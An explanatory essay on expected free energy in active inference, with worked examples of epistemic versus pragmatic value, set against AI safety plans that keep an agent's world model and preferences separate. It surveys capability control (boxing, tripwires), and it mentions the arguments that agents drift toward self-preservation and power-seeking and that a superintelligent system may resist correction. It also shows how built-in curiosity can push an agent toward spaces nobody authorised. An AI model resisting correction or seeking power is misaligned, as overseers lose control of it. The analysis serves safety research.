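# Epistemic and Pragmatic Value in Expected Free Energy: Are an Agent's Built-in Drives Capabilities or Values?

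## World models, preferences and the two ways of controlling an agent

Active inference is a mathematical theory of perception and behaviour in which an agent ranks its possible courses of action by their expected free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed the theory from the free energy principle. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, summarises that principle as the claim that, roughly, all of an agent's cognitive behaviour can be described as minimising free energy, a measure of how poorly the agent's internal model fits its environment. Researchers have used active inference to model human choices and psychiatric disorders, and to control robots.

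The scoring rule dates from about 2015. In *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), Friston, Rigoli and colleagues showed that the score divides into extrinsic value, for reaching outcomes the agent prefers, and epistemic value, for reducing its uncertainty about what causes them. In *Active inference and learning* (2016), Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues used "pragmatic" instead of "extrinsic", and that is now the usual term.

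The epistemic part of expected free energy leads an active inference agent to explore because learning itself counts toward its objective. Most other artificial agents explore because a designer added randomness or a bonus for novelty, or because what they learn will bring in more reward later. It is therefore hard to say whether an active inference agent's curiosity is a capability or a value. The answer matters because one popular plan for controlling powerful artificial agents assumes that engineers can handle the two separately.

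### An agent that plans with a world model

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from one of two rooms, east or west. It cannot see into either room from the hallway, but a sign in the hallway names the correct room nine times in ten. The usual formal description of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Zhu (2026) uses in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* as the common framework for a scattered literature. At each moment t the world is in a hidden state s (where the parcel is). The agent receives an observation o (what the sign reads) and takes an action a. Two sets of probabilities tie these together:

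- p(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
- p(o | s), the chance of observing o when the world is in state s.

The agent's world model is its own version of these probabilities. Zhu points out that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and many other things. The narrower sense is enough for active inference.

The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in. To revise the belief, it first uses the world model to predict how the state may have changed since the last observation. It then updates by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. The robot starts at 50:50, and when it reads "east", its belief that the parcel is in the east room rises to 0.9. If there is a one-in-five chance that somebody moves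 the parcel to the other room before the next observation, the prediction step lowers that belief to 0.74, and a second "east" from the sign raises it to about 0.96. The updated belief contains everything in the robot's history that bears on its next decision, so the robot doesn't need to store the history.

The agent chooses what to do by running its world model forward from its current belief for each candidate action, or sequence of actions, and scoring the predicted futures. If the robot believes with probability 0.96 that the parcel is to the east, and the parcel stays where it is, the robot finds it in about 96 of every 100 imagined runs of walking east. The agent's next action depends on how it scores these futures, and active inference scores them differently from rival approaches.

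### Measuring what the agent knows

Saying how much an agent knows, or how much a look at the sign would teach it, takes a few quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is the average surprise of an outcome, where the surprise of an outcome with probability p is log(1/p):

H(X) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x))

*A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) illustrates entropy with marbles in an urn. With four equally likely colours, the entropy of a draw is 2 bits. With probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the draw is easier to guess and the entropy falls to 1.75 bits. Bits come from base-2 logarithms, but the active inference literature mostly uses natural logarithms, which give nats. The robot's 50:50 belief has an entropy of one bit, or about 0.693 nats.

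The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. When the sign moves the robot's belief from 50:50 to 90:10, the divergence of the new belief from the old one is 0.368 nats. Swapping the two beliefs in the formula gives 0.511 nats, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

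Mutual information measures how much you learn, on average, about one thing by seeing another. Pinkard and Waller put coloured shapes in their urn and ask how much you can learn about a shape's colour from a black-and-white photograph of it. If each shape comes in only one of the four colours, the photograph gives you all 2 bits. If it narrows the four colours down to two, it gives you 1 bit, and if colour and shape are independent, it gives you none.

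The mutual information between a hidden state and a future observation equals the average divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the observation, taken over all possible observations. The robot can therefore calculate how much information it should expect from the sign before looking at it. Either reading would shift its belief by 0.368 nats, so the expected gain is 0.368 nats. This is also the drop in entropy, from 0.693 nats before the look to 0.325 after it. A broken sign that was right only half the time would have an expected gain of zero. In active inference, this expected gain is called epistemic value.

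### Wants in the form of a probability distribution

In reinforcement learning, the mainstream approach to building agents that learn by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and the agent tries to maximize the total. An active inference agent instead has a preference distribution, which is a probability distribution that assigns high probability to wanted outcomes and low probability to unwanted ones. Its preferences therefore take the same mathematical form as its beliefs.

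It is easy to convert between rewards and preference distributions. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) turn a reward R into a preference distribution C by making C proportional to exp(λR), where λ is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent prefers higher rewards. If finding the parcel is worth 3, finding an empty room is worth 0 and λ is 1, the preference distribution gives the parcel a probability of 0.953 and the empty room 0.047. The logarithms of those probabilities differ by exactly 3, which recovers the original difference in reward. Da Costa and colleagues also prove that when the agent can see the state directly and λ grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy maximises expected reward.

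So the format by itself takes nothing away from the reward maximiser. Two other things do change.

Log probabilities are measured in nats, as information is, so the agent can add how well it expects outcomes to match its preferences to how much it expects to learn. Wei counts this shared unit among the main attractions of expected free energy. But it also means that the strength of the preferences the designer specifies determines how much learning counts relative to them. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a reward maximiser does, whereas doubling λ in an active inference agent widens the gap between the parcel and the empty room from 3 nats to 6 while the sign is still worth 0.368 nats, so the agent becomes relatively less curious.

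Active inference also places the agent's preferences inside its model of the world. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) describes the preference distribution as one factor in a deliberately biased model, in which the agent's goals tend to come true. A conventional planner starts from a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. On this account, an active inference agent instead supposes that it has achieved its goals and infers which actions would most probably have led there. The agent still forecasts with its unbiased beliefs, and the bias enters when it scores the forecasts.

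The bias can still affect what the agent knows. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, write that such an agent learns a model tailored to its preferences, which need not be an accurate picture of what causes its observations. This happens because the agent explores most where it also expects to find something it prefers. For example, a robot with no use for the basement may never learn what is down there. An agent's world model can therefore depend on its preferences even when the two are stored separately in memory.

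### Two ways to control an agent, and the hope of keeping them apart

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the ways of keeping an advanced artificial agent safe into two families. Capability control limits what the agent can do. The EA Forum's wiki lists Bostrom's examples: boxing (reducing the agent's contact with the outside world), incentive methods, stunting (limiting its faculties or its information) and tripwires that detect trouble and shut it off. The other family, which Bostrom called motivation selection and which can more plainly be called "value control", shapes what the agent aims at. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* entry gives examples ranging from writing the goals down directly to starting with a system whose motives are already decent and making it smarter. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom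 held that whichever family people rely on must be working before the system becomes superintelligent, since the system may be able to resist correction afterwards.

Value control also requires distinguishing final goals from instrumental ones. An agent pursues a final goal, sometimes called a terminal goal, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. For a reward-maximising robot, reading the sign is instrumental because it helps the robot get the parcel. Instrumental goals worry safety researchers because many different final goals lead to the same ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a long line of arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking arise under almost any final goal because they are useful for achieving it.

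One appealing plan, given these two families, is to make the world model as good as possible, since knowing things is not in itself wanting anything, and to keep the agent's preferences in a separate part that people can read and correct. The forum essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* presents an optimistic version of this plan. It predicts that world models will form a separate module built from concepts people would recognise, and claims that being able to read that module completely would be enough to align the system. Another post, *decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, divides an agent into goals, the capacity to act, awareness of its situation and the capacity to plan, and observes that people already get these from different places. For example, a patient supplies the goal of getting well, and a doctor supplies the diagnosis and the plan. The survey *Towards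 Safe World Models* (2026) notes that keeping prediction apart from evaluation also lets an investigator tell a wrong forecast from an unsafe choice when something goes wrong.

Bengio and colleagues have developed this idea furthest. They propose a Predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world and has no preferences about what happens. It learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of its answers never feed back into its training. Any agency the system needs goes into ordinary program code around the Predictor, where people can audit it.

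In many trained systems, the world model and the preferences cannot be separated so neatly. According to *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum summary of an argument by Beren Millidge, one common kind of reinforcement learning produces agents with no separate world model or planner. They learn directly which actions lead to reward, and developers like them because they take little compute to run. Such agents can still know how their environment works. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves, for environments whose state the agent can see, that any agent that comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Someone who knows the agent's goals can recover the model from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*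 (2026) extends the result to hidden states and chance. An agent that meets these conditions therefore has the knowledge, but it may be spread through the same parts of the system that choose its actions.

Active inference agents should be easier cases, because they always have an explicit world model and the designer writes the preference distribution by hand. The difficulty with them, described in a comment under the post on decomposing agency, is that capable agents make plans to improve their own awareness, which ties their knowledge to their goals.

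Bengio and colleagues address a similar objection, that a competitive system would have to run experiments and ask questions. They answer that the surrounding code can do this. If a learned component chooses which tools to call, a call should count as a success when it brings the Predictor closer to its ideal answer, regardless of its other effects. This may well be safer than letting the component pursue outcomes in the world. But a component judged this way has something very close to learning as its goal, so someone has to decide how much it may do to achieve that goal.

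Expected free energy builds such a goal into the agent from the start. A reward maximiser with equal rewards for every outcome would have no reason to prefer any action. But if the parcel robot has a flat preference distribution, with every outcome equally probable, it still walks into one of the rooms, because opening a door would settle where the parcel is. The robot would gain 0.693 nats by doing so, against 0.368 for reading the sign and nothing for standing still. Because people keep moving the parcel, the robot's uncertainty rises again to half a nat by the next step, so it has reason to keep checking. Anyone who inspected its preference distribution would find no sign of this goal.

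Some active inference researchers regard this as a strength. *Regimes of Expectations* (2019), a paper on social conformity, faults reward-based theories for missing that resolving uncertainty is valuable "in and of itself", and describes a motivation entirely independent of expected utility. But this motivation makes it harder to improve an agent's world model freely while leaving its wants alone. The robot stops opening doors once it is told where the parcel is and who moves it when. A richer model that includes a locked office with unknown contents gives it a reason to get into the office, although nobody has changed its preferences.

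## How expected free energy divides into information and preference

Expected free energy, written G, gives each plan a single score. Its definition has no separate terms for curiosity and reward, but both appear after a few lines of algebra. The parcel robot's interest in the locked office comes from one of them.

A smaller example makes the algebra easier to follow. An agent thinks a hidden fact is equally likely to be A or B. It can stay in a room that is certain to be warm, where it will learn nothing, or go and read a sign that shows which is true. Its preference distribution gives the warm room a probability of 0.4 and each of the two possible signs 0.3, so it mildly prefers warmth and is indifferent between A and B. Nothing it does later will depend on the fact, so the sign has no value of information in the economist's sense, which is the extra reward an agent can get by acting on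 the information.

### From the definition to the two values

Let π be a plan, s the hidden state and o the observation that the plan leads to. Q stands for the agent's unbiased forecasts and beliefs. P stands for the biased model, in which the agent's preferences tend to come true. The definition is

G(π) = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P(o,s)]

where E is an average over the states and observations that the agent forecasts under the plan. Lower scores are better.

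The product rule of probability splits the biased model into two factors, P(o,s) = C(o) · P(s|o). C is the preference distribution, and all of the bias is in it. The other factor, P(s|o), is just what an observation implies about the hidden state. Putting both into the definition gives

G(π) = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P(s|o) − ln C(o)]

The next step is an approximation. P(s|o) is the exactly correct belief to hold after seeing o, and in most realistic problems it takes too much computation to find, so the agent uses an approximate belief Q(s|o,π) instead. The derivation assumes that this belief is accurate and swaps it in:

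G(π) ≈ E[ln Q(s|π) − ln Q(s|o,π) − ln C(o)]

Collecting the terms that involve beliefs gives

G(π) ≈ −E[ln C(o)] − E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)]

For any one observation, the average inside the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's new belief from its old one. So the last line is

G(π) ≈ −E[ln C(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o,π)‖Q(s|π))]

The first average is the pragmatic value and the second is the epistemic value, so G = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value). For a plan with several steps, the agent usually adds up the scores of the steps. Researchers dispute whether the theory requires the minus sign in front of the epistemic value, but all agents built on G use it.

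In the example, staying has a pragmatic value of ln 0.4, or −0.916, and an epistemic value of zero, so it scores 0.916. Looking has a pragmatic value of ln 0.3, or −1.204, whichever sign turns up. It also settles a 50:50 question, which is worth 0.693 nats, so it scores 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511. The agent looks. Without the information term it would compare 1.204 with 0.916 and stay in the warm room. (Some agents sample their plans instead of always taking the best one, as in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024). With the usual exponential weighting, such an agent would look six times in ten.)

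The preferences appear only in the pragmatic term. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) makes the corresponding point that the information gain depends only on the agent's forecasts. Changing the preference distribution can change whether the sign's 0.693 nats are enough to get the agent out of the warm room, but it doesn't change how much information the sign offers.

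Recent work still relies on the easily overlooked assumption that the agent's beliefs are accurate. The derivation in *Mind Dreamer* (2026), for example, assumes ideal or near-ideal inference. Millidge and colleagues show that when inference is inaccurate, G gains a third term, equal to the average divergence of the agent's approximate belief from the correct one. This term is never negative, so inaccurate inference should make a plan look worse. An agent that omits the term can instead overestimate how much it will learn.

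### The curiosity weight

One nat of information counts for exactly as much as one unit of log preference in the standard formula. A designer who wants a different rate can multiply the epistemic value by a curiosity weight β:

G(π) = −(pragmatic value) − β · (epistemic value)

Looking scores 0.288 worse on preference (1.204 − 0.916) but gains 0.693 nats of information, so the agent looks whenever β is greater than 0.288/0.693, or about 0.415.

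The standard formula sets β to 1, but the strength of the preferences still shifts the balance, as doubling λ did for the parcel robot. Cubing the three preference probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one is enough to keep this agent in the warm room. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, observe that the core theory does not specify the exchange rate between nats and reward. (They use the letter β for the number that multiplies the rewards, so the curiosity weight is one divided by their β.)

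Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, give one reason for preferring some weights to others. Their agent chooses experiments both to learn an unknown quantity and to get good results along the way. They prove that its beliefs converge on the truth if the experiments can be used to distinguish the right hypothesis from the wrong ones and β is always at least as large as the smallest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available experiments. This is the same kind of ratio as the 0.415 above. The number of experiments required by their guarantee grows in proportion to β, so a very large β is not better.

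### Signs that are sometimes wrong

So far the sign has always been right. Wei writes the information gain as the entropy of the observation the agent expects, minus the noise, which is the entropy that would remain if the agent already knew the hidden state. This form makes the effect of errors easy to see. In every row below, the agent expects "A" or "B" with equal probability, so the noise and the information gain add up to the observation's entropy of 0.693 nats.

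| Sign | Noise (nats) | Information gain (nats) | Score for looking | Choice (staying scores 0.916) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0.693 | 0.511 | Look |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.836 | Look |
| Right 75% of the time | 0.562 | 0.131 | 1.073 | Stay |
| Random | 0.693 | 0 | 1.204 | Stay |

With these preferences, the agent will leave the warm room for the sign only if the sign is right at least about 86% of the time. For the sign that is right 75% of the time, the agent would leave only if its curiosity weight exceeded 2.2.

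The 75% sign also shows how inaccurate beliefs can affect what the agent does. After reading "A", the agent should believe A with probability 0.75. If its approximate inference gives 0.9 instead, and the agent leaves out the error term, it will calculate that the sign provides 0.368 nats of information and go to look at it.

All four signs are equally surprising, because the agent can never predict the reading better than a coin toss. An agent that sought surprise would therefore value the random sign as highly as the perfect one. This is a familiar problem for artificial agents that are rewarded for failing to predict what comes next. One placed in front of a television showing static may never leave, because it will never learn to predict the static. An agent that seeks information gain avoids this problem as long as it knows that the static is noise, because the picture, though unpredictable,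 has no bearing on anything the agent is uncertain about.

Information gain ignores noise in observations of a state, but it can fail to ignore noise when the state itself keeps changing at random. The random sign in the table gives a random reading of a fixed fact. If the agent's world model instead treats the sign's display as a hidden state that changes at random every minute, each look tells the agent what the display currently shows, and the information gain is 0.693 nats every time. Kandemir and Çelikok show that the information term never falls below the randomness of the world itself when an agent sees the state of its world directly. That randomness is zero only if the world is deterministic. They prove that on some tasks this term makes the agent lose reward at a steady rate for as long as it runs, even if it knows exactly how the world behaves and what is rewarding.

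### Current states and lasting parameters

The remedy is to separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is about the current state of the world, such as where the parcel is this morning. The other is about the lasting parameters that govern the world, such as how often people move parcels or how reliable the sign is. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes curiosity about parameters as resolving uncertainty about "what would happen if I did that?" The active inference literature calls information about states "salience" and information about parameters "novelty". *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) adds a third kind of uncertainty, about which states and parameters the model should contain, known as its structure.

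With θ for the parameters, the full score has three terms. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, write it as

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o,π)‖Q(s|π))] − E[D(Q(θ|o,s,π)‖Q(θ))]

An agent's curiosity about parameters runs out as it learns them. Suppose a door in the building leads to either a staircase or a cupboard, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Opening the door has an expected information gain of 0.693 nats, and opening it again adds nothing. However the agent learns what is behind the door, its total expected gain cannot exceed 0.693 nats. The agent stays curious about a state that keeps changing, which is why the parcel robot keeps checking the rooms.

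*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) reports a simulation in which an agent faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. On every trial, a new hidden condition determines the reward, and the agent can learn the condition by visiting a cue. The agent also faces a gate whose behavior it does not know at first, but it retains what it learns about the gate from one trial to the next. On early trials the gate offers more information than the cue, so the agent probes it. As the agent learns how the gate behaves, it probes less and visits the cue more, and its reward rate climbs back to 100%. A comparison agent that knew the gate from the start went straight to the cue on the first trial. The learning agent switched from the gate to the cue without being told when to, because it had less left to learn about the gate.

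Furutanpey and Dustdar use only the parameter information term. They describe it as the agent's expected surprise about the next state minus the part that learning cannot remove, so it drops to zero once the agent understands a source of noise. They leave out the state term because their agents see the whole state and the term would reward them for unpredictability. They also add a penalty for unpredictable transitions, which standard expected free energy does not have. Kandemir and Çelikok also point out that when an agent sees the whole state, the state term already contains the parameter information, so adding the two terms counts it twice.

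Because parameter information runs out, it is hard to find one curiosity weight that suits an agent's whole life. After n tries of an action, the information left in another try shrinks roughly as 1/n, whereas the error in the agent's estimate of the action's value shrinks only as 1/√n. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that, with a fixed weight, there are tasks on which an agent that always takes the best-scoring action has a real chance of permanently abandoning the best action, because its curiosity fades before its estimate can recover from unlucky results. They instead use the square root of the information gain, scaled to the range of rewards at stake, which amounts to a weight that grows as the agent learns. The condition in Li and colleagues' theorem also requires a larger β as the available information shrinks, unless the cost of the experiments falls too.

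### When one of the terms drops out

With a flat preference distribution, plans differ only in how much information they are expected to provide, so the agent favors the most informative one. *Active inference* (2019) makes this point, and the parcel robot was an example of it. In the warm-room example, staying then scores 1.099 and looking 0.405, and the agent looks whenever β is above zero. *Sophisticated Inference* identifies this rule with optimal Bayesian design, a statistical method Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, in which a scientist runs the experiment expected to teach the most. Li and colleagues get the same rule by setting the cost of every outcome to zero.

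At the other extreme, an agent with nothing left to learn pursues only its preferences. Once the agent in the example has read the sign, G is 1.204 for a second look and 0.916 for staying, so it goes back to the warm room. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) arranges the special cases of G between these extremes, from optimal Bayesian design to Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of maximising expected utility under uncertainty.

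A very uncertain agent can still behave as if it had no curiosity, because the information term affects its choice only if some plans would teach it more than others. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, discusses a case of this that Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries had proved earlier. In the textbook model of tracking and control, the state responds linearly to actions and all the noise is Gaussian and of fixed size. The agent's actions then change which state it expects to be in but not how sure it will be about that state. Every action therefore has the same information value, so the agent chooses based only on its preferences.

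Corva restores the curiosity by making the sensor noisier with distance. In a one-dimensional example with fixed noise, staying put and moving two units away are equally informative. If the noise grows with distance from the starting point, staying provides about 0.55 nats of information and moving about 0.17. Corva changed only the world model, not the objective or the preferences.

### The same score as risk plus ambiguity

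Researchers often divide G in another way:

G(π) = D(Q(o|π)‖C(o)) + E[H(P(o|s))]

The first term, risk, is the divergence of the outcomes the agent forecasts from the outcomes it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is the noise it expects in its observations. Champion and colleagues prove that risk plus ambiguity equals the sum written with pragmatic and epistemic value. In the example, looking at the perfect sign has a risk of 0.511 and no ambiguity, so it again scores 0.511. Looking at the 75% sign has a risk of 0.511 and an ambiguity of 0.562, so it scores 1.073, as in the table.

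(The equality needs preferences over observations. Many papers measure risk over hidden states instead, and Champion and colleagues show that this version is in general only an upper bound on G. Some preferences over observations can't even be turned into preferences over states. If a sign is right 60% of the time, no wish about the hidden fact amounts to wanting it to read "A" 80% of the time.)

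The two divisions agree because the entropy of the reading, 0.693 nats, is part of both the preference term of 1.204 and the information gain in the first division, and it cancels when the agent combines them. But they give quite different explanations of why the agent looks. In terms of risk, the agent "wants" warmth only 40% of the time, and staying would give it warmth 100% of the time, so looking brings its outcomes closer to the mix it prefers. This explanation doesn't involve curiosity. When the agent can see the state of the world directly, Da Costa and colleagues define G as just this kind of divergence between expected and preferred outcomes. A machine that produced the three outcomes at random in the proportions 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would then get a perfect score of zero.

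The agent's behavior also depends on which term an engineer removes. Without the information term, the agent stays in the warm room. Without the ambiguity term, it goes to look at any sign, even the random one, because the risk of looking is 0.511 however unreliable the sign is. Ambiguity is therefore not the same as curiosity, and G does not by itself determine how it should be divided into two drives. Dividing it into pragmatic and epistemic value makes it easier to tell what an agent is after, because the epistemic term contains all of the information gain and none of the preferences, while risk mixes the preferences with part of the information gain.

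The choice between the two divisions is arbitrary only when β is 1. Otherwise, the score is risk, plus β times ambiguity, plus (1 − β) times the entropy of the forecast observations, which no longer cancels. A designer who adjusts curiosity by changing β therefore has to treat information and preference as separate quantities, which the original formula did not require.

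## Whether the information term follows from the theory or is a design choice

A designer can remove the information term, shrink it or replace it with another motive only if somebody chose to put it in the formula. If curiosity instead follows from having a world model and acting on it, anyone who builds a capable planner also gets an agent whose curiosity extends to locked offices. Supporters of active inference have often claimed that curiosity does follow in this way, and they count this as an advantage over reinforcement learning.

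### The argument that a free energy minimiser must be curious

The argument starts from variational free energy, which an agent minimises when it perceives. For an observation o that the agent has already made, it is

F = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P(o,s)]

where the average is over the agent's new belief about the hidden state. F is the sum of two costs. Complexity is how far the observation has moved the agent's belief, and inaccuracy is how poorly the new belief explains the observation. When the parcel robot reads "east" on the hallway sign and updates correctly, the complexity is 0.368 nats and the inaccuracy 0.325. They add up to 0.693, which is exactly the surprise of a reading that had a probability of one half. No belief can bring F below that surprise, so F is an upper bound on it.

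Friston and his co-authors extend this from perception to action with an argument about self-consistency. Millidge and colleagues restate it as a reductio ad absurdum, which goes roughly as follows:

1. By the free energy principle, everything about an organism that can change does so in a way that minimises free energy, including whatever determines its plans.
2. An agent's prior beliefs about which plans it will follow drive its choice of plan.
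3. If the agent expected to follow plans that don't minimise free energy, it would follow them, and so it would not be the free energy minimiser described in the first premise.
4. The only self-consistent expectation is therefore that it will choose plans that minimise free energy in the future.
5. Since the agent can't know its future observations, it has to average over the ones it forecasts, and this average is the expected free energy, G.

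The first premise is the free energy principle itself, and the next three steps are reasonable if you grant it. None of these four includes an information term. The curiosity comes entirely from the fifth step, which assumes that G is F averaged over future observations.

### The change of sign

Millidge and colleagues reject that assumption. They average F over the forecast observations, change nothing else, and call the result the free energy of the future, or FEF. The two scores look almost the same:

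FEF(π) = E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln P(o,s)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P(o,s)]

FEF starts with the belief the agent will hold after the observation, as F does. G starts with the belief it holds before. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves E[ln Q(s|o,π) − ln Q(s|π)], which is the expected information gain, so

G = FEF − (information gain)

FEF also divides into inaccuracy plus complexity, and its complexity is the same information gain, added instead of subtracted. The sign moves the robot's belief by 0.368 nats, which is a penalty in F and in FEF but a benefit in G. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is in G "by construction" and doesn't come from extending free energy minimisation into the future.

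They also point out that G lacks the property that made F worth minimising. FEF is an upper bound on the expected surprise of a plan's outcomes, measured against the agent's preferences, so minimising FEF limits that surprise. With accurate inference, G is a lower bound on the expected surprise, so minimising G doesn't limit it. The warm-room agent that minimises G accepts a higher expected surprise when it leaves to read the sign.

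Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement that keeps the curiosity and has a simpler starting point. The free energy of the expected future, or FEEF, is the divergence between what the agent forecasts and what it wants, taken over states and observations together:

FEEF(π) = D(Q(o,s|π)‖P(o,s))

It contains the same information term as G, with the same sign. It also reduces to F once the observation is made, so an agent could use one quantity for both perceiving and planning. G can't do this, so *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes discrete active inference as minimising F for perception and, separately, G for action.

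The warm-room agent would score its options as follows under the three quantities, assuming that its inference is accurate. Lower is better.

| Plan | G | FEF | FEEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the warm room | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Look at a perfect sign | 0.511 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| Look at a sign that is right 75% of the time | 1.073 | 1.204 | 0.511 |
| Look at a random sign | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0.511 |

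In the FEF column, the agent is indifferent to information. A more reliable sign has a higher complexity penalty, but its readings also fit the hidden fact better, and the two effects cancel. Millidge and colleagues therefore overstate their case a little when they write that FEF actively discourages exploration.

The penalty does change the agent's choice if the preferences enter the biased model differently. If the model treats the wanted outcomes as equally likely whether the hidden fact is A or B, FEF for the perfect sign rises to 1.897, and the agent prefers to look at the random one. With the same change, G is 1.204 for every sign, so even an agent that minimises G no longer favours informative signs. Whether it seeks information therefore depends on the form of the biased model as well as on the choice of G.

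The FEEF column shows a drawback of the replacement. FEEF equals G minus the ambiguity, so it gives the agent a second reason to explore by favoring places where observations are hard to predict. Millidge and colleagues mention this extra drive, which in the example makes the agent leave the warm room for an uninformative sign.

The equations in this argument are not in doubt, and Champion and colleagues report that researchers now recognise that variational and expected free energy are very different quantities. Defenders of expected free energy have instead looked for another way to derive it.

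### Derivations from physics

One alternative to the self-consistency argument begins with physics. A living body keeps its temperature and chemistry within narrow ranges while energy and matter flow through it. A system like this is at a nonequilibrium steady state, meaning that over a long enough time it settles into a fixed distribution over its possible states. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) treats this distribution as the system's preferences. It then uses expected free energy to derive the system's dynamics from the distribution, whereas the usual calculation derives the distribution from the dynamics.

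An appendix to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* makes it possible to see how much the steady state settles by itself. It considers a family of scores,

risk + k · ambiguity

where risk is measured over states and k is zero or more. (The paper writes k as β, but it isn't the curiosity weight.) The value of k depends on the system. It compares how uncertain you would be about which plan the system had followed, if you knew only where it ended up, with how uncertain you would be about its observations.

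The paper proves that, for every k, a system reaches its steady state exactly when the average score of its plans equals their average surprise. When k = 0, the score is the one used in KL control, an established engineering method that gives an agent no reason to prefer clear observations. When k = 1, it is G. To single out k = 1, the paper relies on a stronger claim from Friston's earlier work, that the most likely paths of such systems are those that minimise expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues object that this approach only replaces the problem of justifying G with that of justifying the family of scores.

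In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues offer a more direct derivation, which draws on earlier work with Alessandro Barp and others. They describe an agent and its environment as one random process and ask how probable each course of action is, given the agent's history. Using standard rules of probability, they rewrite the surprise of a course of action as an average of four terms. Two of them make up G, and the other two cancel if the agent is "precise", meaning that a full description of what happens in the environment fixes everything the agent observes and does. They defend this assumption by arguing that people are large objects subject to classical mechanics, unlike particles jostled by heat.

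The assumption also removes part of what the derivation is supposed to explain. If the environment fixes the agent's observations, an observation has no noise once you know the state, so the ambiguity term is always zero and only risk remains. In the table above, only the perfect sign could exist, because whatever makes the 75% sign go wrong would count as part of the environment's state. Da Costa and colleagues recover the sum of pragmatic and epistemic value, but in general only as a bound on the quantity they derived.

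Champion and colleagues find the same gap in a related derivation that Friston, Da Costa, Sajid and others published in 2023. That derivation applies to systems with almost no random fluctuations, for which the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston and his co-authors acknowledge this and explain that people keep the term in applications so that the agent will seek out situations it can observe clearly. This is a sensible engineering reason, but it makes the term a design choice in any agent with noisy sensors.

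Using physics to show that agents must be curious raises another problem. In Da Costa and colleagues' derivation, an agent's "preferences" are the probabilities of what will happen to it and its environment, given its history. They therefore say that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit model and preferences. This includes agents that never go out of their way to learn anything. Since the description fits curious and incurious agents equally well, it can be useful for comparing them, but it doesn't show that incurious agents are impossible.

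### Which formula has a justification

Champion and colleagues approach the problem from the formulas instead of the physics. They collect four ways of writing expected free energy from the literature and ask whether one definition can yield all of them. The four are:

- information gain and pragmatic value;
- risk over observations, plus ambiguity;
- risk over states, plus ambiguity;
- an "expected energy" minus the entropy of the states the agent forecasts.

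If you start from risk over observations plus ambiguity, you can recover the other three formulations of expected free energy, though you get the versions with risk over states and expected energy only as upper bounds. But Champion and colleagues find no derivation of this starting point from first principles, and the only support they find for it is its intuitive appeal.

A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derives risk over states plus ambiguity from the assumption that an agent will reach the states it prefers. From there, however, you can recover only the version with expected energy. The version with information gain becomes a lower bound, and minimising a lower bound doesn't minimise the quantity it bounds. The derivation therefore doesn't justify the formula that contains curiosity explicitly.

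The difference can change what an agent does. With a flat preference distribution over its three outcomes, the warm-room agent went to look at the sign. Suppose its preferences are instead flat over the four states, in which the agent is in the room or at the sign and the fact is A or B. Risk over states is then 0.693 both for staying and for looking at the perfect sign, and neither involves any ambiguity, so the agent has no reason to look. It would still avoid the 75% sign, which scores 1.255, so it avoids unclear observations without seeking information. The earlier agent was more inclined to look partly because two of its three equally preferred outcomes were readings of the sign.

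This makes it harder to say that an agent without preferences is left with curiosity. Someone has to decide whether the agent is indifferent between outcomes or between states. In this example, a flat distribution over outcomes makes the agent curious, but a flat distribution over states does not.

### Curiosity as a prior belief

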